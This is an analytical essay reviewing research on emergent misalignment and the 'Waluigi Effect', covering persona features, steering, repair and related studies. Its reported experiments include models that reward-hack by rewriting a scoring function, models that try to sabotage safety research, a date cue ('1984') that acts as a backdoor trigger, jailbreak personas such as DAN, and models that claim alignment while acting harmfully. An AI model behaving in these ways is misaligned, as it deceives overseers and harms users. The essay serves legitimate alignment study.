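A cleaner test would use a base model that had never read about AI assistants. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931. The project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name talkie-lm, lists 260 billion tokens of English training text. It also offers a twin trained on modern text, with the same design and amount of training computation, for comparing the two kinds of text. One could fine-tune both models on the same bad examples and see whether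 only the modern one starts acting like a villain.

Talkie's chat version is unsuitable because its developers trained it partly on the judgments of a language model, which could have passed on a modern assistant's manners. Subtly dangerous medical advice would be a better choice for fine-tuning than insecure Python, since Talkie's training text predates digital computers. If Talkie became broadly malicious, that would show that the villain doesn't depend on modern assistants. But the model could still have drawn on older villains, since writing from before 1931 has plenty of poisoners and treacherous servants, and Karel Čapek's robots had already wiped out humanity on stage.

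### Training a model to be good, then trying to corrupt it

OpenAI's June 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* comes close to testing the training claim directly, by giving one of two similar models more training in good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations that called for them. These conversations made up 5% of the data used in one model's reinforcement learning. The baseline model received the same amount of training on the ordinary data mixture.

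The trained model behaved better on 44 of 53 tests that differed from its training data. This result is encouraging but consistent with Nardo's theory, in which a luigi is supposed to behave well. The researchers' attempts to bring out the opposite behavior are the relevant test of the theory.

The first experiments used prompts. One prompt told the model to play a bad medical adviser who is overconfident and leaves out important information. Across five health and mental-health tests, scored from 0 to 1, the baseline model's average fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the model with the extra training fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A second harmful persona lowered the baseline model's score by 0.211 and the other model's by 0.032. When the prompt described a careful medical adviser instead, both models improved by about 0.09. The extra training had therefore made the model harder to push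 toward bad behavior in particular, rather than less responsive to instructions in general.

The better-trained model was harder to flip, by a factor of two in one case and more than six in the other. This comes close to directly refuting the training claim, at least for prompts like these.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, as other teams had done to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far scores fell on each test for two models, one from before reinforcement learning and the one trained on beneficial traits.

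| Test | Fall without the training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, and their HealthBench scores fell by nearly the same amount. The model with no reinforcement learning also became worse at everything else, while the other kept most of its good behaviour outside medicine.

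The fine-tuning comparison is less well controlled than the prompt comparison. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a model that had been through reinforcement learning with one that hadn't, so they can't tell whether the beneficial traits protected the model or whether a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind would have done the same. The traits could even have made the model slightly more fragile, with the rest of the training hiding the effect. I think this is unlikely, because the prompt experiment used a baseline with equal training and also suggested that the traits protect the model. But Jagadeesh and colleagues call the fine-tuning evidence preliminary.

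They suggest that a model may learn many characters from its original text, that a little fine-tuning may bring one of them out only shallowly, and that longer reinforcement learning may entrench it. On this view the assistant is still one character among many, as Nardo thought, but good training digs it in. (The same would presumably be true of a bad character, which the authors also worry about.)

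The study does not rule out a waluigi that survived all this and could still emerge in response to an untested cue. The researchers tried a handful of prompts and one kind of harmful fine-tuning.

### The Terminator in 1984

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), from another project involving Evans, shows that a cue of this kind can exist. The researchers fine-tuned a model on benevolent goals matching those of the Terminator that protects people in the later films. When they told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals instead. In the first film, which was released and set in 1984, the Terminator has come to kill.

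This appears to be the best evidence so far for Nardo's training claim. The researchers trained a model to have good goals, and afterwards telling it that the year was 1984 was enough to bring out the opposite. An ordinary assistant would presumably not react this way, so the training made the bad behaviour easier to elicit, almost exactly as Nardo claimed.

The model was recalling a known character who has an evil version. It identified the character from fine-tuning and the film from the date. It must have learned the connection between 1984 and the evil version from text about the films, because storing a reversed copy of its good goals would not link that copy to 1984 in particular.

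A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on the goals of a benevolent character with no evil version, such as Mary Poppins. The model could then be given different cues, including being told that the year is 1910 or 1984. If training on goodness creates its own opposite, some cue should make the model malevolent. The model should stay benevolent if the Terminator result is only recall of that character's evil version.

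I think recall is the better explanation, but it isn't completely reassuring. An AI assistant is more like the Terminator than Mary Poppins, because fiction contains many helpful machines that turn on their owners, and the news contains Bing's chatbot. A model that has learned it is a helpful AI may therefore have also learned about a few evil versions of itself, and Nardo's argument from plots would then be partly right. Still, whether training on good behaviour sets up such a switch seems to depend on what the training examples point to. The Terminator data pointed to one famous character who has changed sides. OpenAI rewarded honesty and caution in conversations on twelve subjects, from law to engineering, and the resulting model was harder to misalign.

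### Permission to cheat

All the experiments on bad behaviour so far used bad examples that someone had prepared on purpose. A study Anthropic published in November 2025 came closer to how a developer might cause the problem by accident. It concerned *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In a test by Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, a model was asked how to improve a classifier that had to pass a test, and it suggested rewriting the scoring function to always return the same number.

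According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary of the Anthropic work, the researchers first gave models factual knowledge about such hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where hacking was possible. The models learned to hack, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research, although they had not been rewarded for sabotage.

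When the hack was described as permitted, the model could still cheat on the task, but the cheating led to less general misconduct. This resembles the control in which a user asked for insecure code for a class. The persona claim explains both results in the same way, since what an action reveals about someone's character depends on whether they were allowed to do it.

Nardo's weighting rule makes this precise. Each hack changes the odds between a bad character and a good one by the ratio

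P(hack | bad) / P(hack | good)

Suppose, for illustration, that a bad assistant hacks half the time and a good one hacks 1% of the time. Each hack then multiplies the odds that the assistant is bad by 50. If the instructions allow hacking, both might hack 90% of the time. A hack then leaves the odds unchanged, so the model can learn to hack without learning that it is bad.

The first argument for the Waluigi Effect was that rules bring out the behavior they forbid. These results support a related idea, that rewarding a model for cheating during training damages its character more if a rule forbids cheating. The damage comes from rewarding the model for breaking the rule, and neither the rule alone nor training the model to obey it would cause this damage.

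Even so, the success of permission doesn't prove that a persona is involved. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied the general technique, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards. Models trained this way showed much less of the trait than models trained on the unaltered data. In one example, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and asking for one of these traits during training reduced that trait while the model still learned the other.

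If the same kind of instruction can stop a model from picking up Spanish, which is morally neutral, it may work because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, so training changes the model less in general. This explanation doesn't involve a villainous persona, and it would predict the same result for reward hacking. Distinguishing it from the persona explanation would require examining what changes inside the model when it learns to cheat.

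## Measurements inside the models

Each layer of a language model represents every token it processes as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In one 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the list has 5,120 entries. Two models can give the same nasty answer for different reasons, and comparing their activations is one way to find out whether they did.

### Finding a trait and pushing on it

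To find out how a model represents malice, a researcher can collect many malicious answers and many decent ones, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

v = (average over malicious answers) − (average over decent answers)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations. So far it is only correlated with malice, and it might track something that accompanies malice, such as swearing. To test whether v causes malice, the researcher *steers* a well-behaved model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it writes, then checks whether it becomes malicious. The researcher also removes v from a misaligned model's activations to see whether the model recovers. Random directions serve as a control, because adding a large enough multiple of any direction makes a model's output incoherent.

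Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Here is an invented example with three traits.

| Character | Kind | Polite | Clever | Cosine with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 1 |
| Reversed assistant | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Film villain | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −0.02 |

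Counting harmful answers can't distinguish the two bad characters, because either might tell a bored user to take expired medication. They differ in manners and intelligence. Inside the model, the villain's direction is almost exactly at a right angle to the assistant's, even though the villain is cruel and the assistant is kind.

Real models have a rough equivalent of this table. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play up to 275 characters and recorded the activations for each. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were among the most similar, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were among the least. When the researchers steered hard away from the assistant, the models often became mystical and theatrical.

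The best-measured opposite of a chatbot is closer to a bard than to a poisoner, so malice doesn't define that end of the axis. Moving away from the assistant's end does make harmful behaviour more likely, and persona-based jailbreaks work better there. However, Lu and colleagues drew their axis from the average of all the characters to the assistant, so the "opposite" depends partly on which characters were included. Activations also have no obvious neutral point to reverse around, unlike the traits in Nardo's table, which each have a natural zero.

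### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, from a large dictionary. They trained theirs, which had 2.1 million features, on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

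The strongest feature was the "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the score on the ordinary misalignment test was still zero.

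The best evidence for the persona claim is that a feature a model uses to represent unpleasant characters in text also controls whether the model behaves like one. However, the method favours finding features that existed before fine-tuning, because a dictionary built from pre-training text is poorly suited to finding anything that fine-tuning created from scratch.

The evidence on inversion is more mixed. One of the ten features, labelled "what not to do", responds to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense, and is about as close as anyone has come to finding a general feature for inversion. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini also sometimes contained references to other personas, including "AntiGPT", DAN and a "bad boy persona". The name AntiGPT fits the idea of a waluigi well, but the model could have learned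 it from jailbreaks that people posted online.

On the other hand, if fine-tuning flipped all of the assistant's traits at once, one would expect it to get facts wrong as well as morals. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. A separate feature for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors.

### Getting the assistant back

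Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a GPT-4o that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and misalignment fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a similar recovery using a different method, in which a model assesses its own answers to ethical questions and learns from the assessment. The researchers tested the method on checkpoints with various levels of misalignment, and all of the checkpoints returned to aligned behaviour.

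Fewer than 150 good examples nearly eliminated the bad answers, which shouldn't happen if the one-way claim applied to training. A defender of the claim could say that the repaired model is pretending. The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code, which is slight evidence that something was left over. But this looks more like a surviving coding habit than a hidden villain.

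Measurements within a single conversation, where Nardo expected the switch, are less clear. Lu and colleagues tracked a conversation between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress. The model drifted away from the assistant persona over many turns until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied an "immersive" state in which a model stops being a detached assistant and fully takes on a role. A small model from Google's Gemma family entered this state at once, while a Llama model drifted into it. The change can therefore be sudden, as Nardo expected, or gradual.

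A model that has shifted into a role-played character can also be steered back. When Danilov and colleagues amplified certain features in the Gemma model, it returned to its assistant persona even after the character had started talking. This result does not show whether a model would recover without steering.

### Where the villain comes from

A feature that exists before fine-tuning must have come from earlier training, so researchers can look for the texts that activate it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this for four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first looked for features that caused misalignment. The strongest was in Gemma 3 27B and responded to attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Turning it up in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with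 at most 35% from fine-tuning the same model on bad advice. The strongest features in the other three models produced misaligned answers between 16% and 35% of the time. Randomly chosen features almost never produced coherent malicious answers.

The team then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and a lot of sarcasm and mockery. Many were blog posts or fan pages about characters.

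This evidence favours Nardo's argument from plots, since the villain seems to come from human writing about villains, which would exist even if nobody had ever built a polite chatbot. It also supports the argument from rules a little, because some features respond to text about getting around restrictions. It supports the argument from traits and signs least, although the Gemma feature is a partial exception because it produces a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant".

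The tracing is only correlational, because nobody removed the pages and retrained a model to see whether the villain disappeared. The million pages also came from a similar public collection, since the developers haven't published their training data. Fine-tuning on the pages themselves produced a misalignment rate of at most 4.6%, in a model that had become incoherent about a third of the time. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, against 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages.

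Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role and doesn't have to teach a new one. That would explain why the assistant itself turns into the villain, which the argument from plots left open. It also fits a finding by Danilov and colleagues, who compared characters that a model plays with characters that it writes about. The played characters kept a core of features associated with the assistant, and the characters in stories lacked it. A villain that speaks in the assistant's place might therefore keep some of the assistant too, which would explain why it talks about being an AI. (The played characters were a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so somebody still needs to try a murderer.)

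### Why general malice is easy to learn

None of this explains why a model trained only to give bad medical advice also becomes misaligned in other areas. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, shows that a model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't achieve this, so the researchers had to penalise the model directly for changing its behaviour outside medicine.

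A comparison of the two kinds of model showed that the general solution was more *efficient*, meaning that it fitted the training examples better for a given size of change to the weights. It was also more *stable*, meaning that small disturbances damaged the fit less. Finally, it had a larger effect on the model's predictions about ordinary pre-training text, which suggests that general malice was already an important concept for the model.

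This result and Nardo's point that flipping a sign is simple share the idea that a broad change can be simpler than a narrow one. But Soligo's team compared general malice with narrow malice, not a reversed assistant with a stock villain, so any bad character the model already knew well could have been the easy option.

Nardo counted the bits needed to describe a change, whereas the efficiency result concerns the change's size. In the invented table, moving from the assistant to its reversal takes 2.3 units, because all three traits have to reverse. Moving to the film villain takes only 1.8 units, because the villain can stay polite and clever. The full reversal is the larger change, even though its description is short. This is only an illustration, since distance between activations isn't the same as the size of a change to the weights, but it shows why an efficient solution need not be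 an inversion.

Soligo's team cautioned that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that they hadn't tested whether the measures predict how a new model will generalise.

### Has the model only lost its inhibitions?

The rival view is that the model only moves back towards the base model, rather than acquiring a villainous persona. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposed this view and gave some early evidence for it. The insecure-code model convincingly played a drunk person, and it answered a Muslim woman's question about God with "As a Muslim, I", as though it were continuing her text. GPT-4o rated the model's answers as far more likely to be human than its own answers.

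The post acknowledged that the "evil numbers" result didn't fit. In a reply, someone on the original project proposed a better test, checking whether the insecure-code model resembles a base model more than the secure-code model does. Any fine-tuning might weaken a chatbot's trained behavior, so comparing the insecure-code model with the original GPT-4o proves little.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) looked for evidence for the rival view inside the network, comparing the base, post-trained and insecure-code versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The base and insecure-code versions gave similar probabilities to an answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans, and the post-trained version gave it a much lower one. Giordani then drew a line from the base model's activations to the post-trained model's. In the deeper layers, the insecure-code model's activations had moved back along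 that line towards the base model's, but this comparison did not include a secure-code model.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, measured movement back towards the base model separately from movement towards a misaligned persona. They also compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a number called its rank. The table shows the results for the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B.

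| Training | Cosine with the direction away from the base model | Cosine with the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | About −0.8 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code, LoRA | About −0.8 | About 0 | 0.1% |
| Insecure code, full | About −0.8 | About −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Secure code, full | About −0.8 | About −0.07 | 0.2% |

All four models moved back towards the base model in much the same way, but only the one that also moved towards the persona became misaligned. This is strong evidence that lost inhibitions don't fully explain the misalignment, at least in this model, because the same shift towards the base happened after training on good code.

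Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the persona direction causes misalignment. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a model that had never had the harmful training produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when random directions were added instead. Adding the direction had only a small effect, and removing it left about half the misalignment in place, so it is part of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

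The same study has the most direct measurement bearing on the inversion claim. If the bad persona were the inverse of the trained assistant, the direction towards it should be opposite to the direction of the changes made in post-training, and the cosine between the two should be close to −1. Its absolute value was about 0.04, so the directions were nearly unrelated. This isn't quite conclusive, because post-training changes many things besides character, and those other changes could hide a reversal confined to a few traits.

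The effect of the fine-tuning method is harder to explain. With the smallest LoRA add-on, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, and the rate fell to 1.3% as the add-on grew. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small add-on lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training brings out a persona that would write such code anyway. On this account, full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. But full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment. It produced about 22% misaligned answers when the training data was bad medical advice, and the misaligned GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues studied had also been fully fine-tuned.

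The post-trained model's higher rate of misalignment under LoRA may not support Nardo's training claim. Insecure code made it misaligned 3.4% of the time, against 1.8% for the base model, the reverse of the earlier base-model test. But the base model had moved slightly further towards the persona, and steering a base model in that direction mostly makes it incoherent. The base model may therefore have learned just as much villainy but been worse at expressing it.

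The researchers also trained a smaller Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the villain persona, and misalignment rose from 24% to 50% instead of falling. This is probably because training still rewarded bad advice, so the weights had to change more in the persona's direction to counteract the steering. The result is a reason to be cautious about crude repairs, but it doesn't show that rewarding good behaviour would backfire.

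Nardo's claim has a mathematical version. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) models a network as a weighted pool of components and proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening Luigi must add weight to a component opposed to Luigi. One condition is that the pool's overall behaviour changes little. Developers post-train a model to change its behaviour, so the theorem doesn't show that post-training strengthens the waluigi.

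### One evil persona or several

Soligo's team found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. This would be consistent with a single villain persona that every bad dataset brings out. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the similarity between directions depended on the format of the data. In the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

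Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's answers were most misaligned on questions that resembled its training data, as measured in the original model's activations. When they instead told the original models to act evil, this pattern was absent on average. They concluded that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. But in Olmo, the evil prompt produced almost exactly the same pattern as fine-tuning. A persona might also appear more readily in some contexts than others. Still, a persona that fades as questions become less like the training data is weaker than the one Nardo described.

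Self-description is another test of whether the character is consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, picked the aligned AI every time, although they gave many harmful answers.

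When shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model also correctly identified 97% of its mildest answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones. The researchers call such models "inverted-persona", meaning that their behaviour doesn't match how they describe themselves, not that the assistant's traits have reversed.

A preliminary analysis of the activations found that harmful behaviour and self-description lay along nearly unrelated directions in every model, including the ones that admitted to being bad. A model that acts harmfully while claiming to be aligned could be a deceptive waluigi, but it seems more likely that fine-tuning can change how a model acts without changing much of what it has learned to say about itself.

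In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play characters. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 19% before fine-tuning. Its answers also became less consistent when it was asked the same question again as the same character.

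Much of the loss in consistency came from fine-tuning of any kind. Across four models, consistency fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The internal evidence is also modest. In a large Qwen model, the activations for 1,000 characters varied along fewer independent directions after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the difference from secure code was about seven percentage points in the final layer and averaged half a point across all layers.

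The questionnaire results are harder to reconcile with the idea of a well-formed villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the scores for caring about others and about fairness dropped. The scores stayed high in the models trained on insecure code, although a film villain or a reversed assistant should score low.
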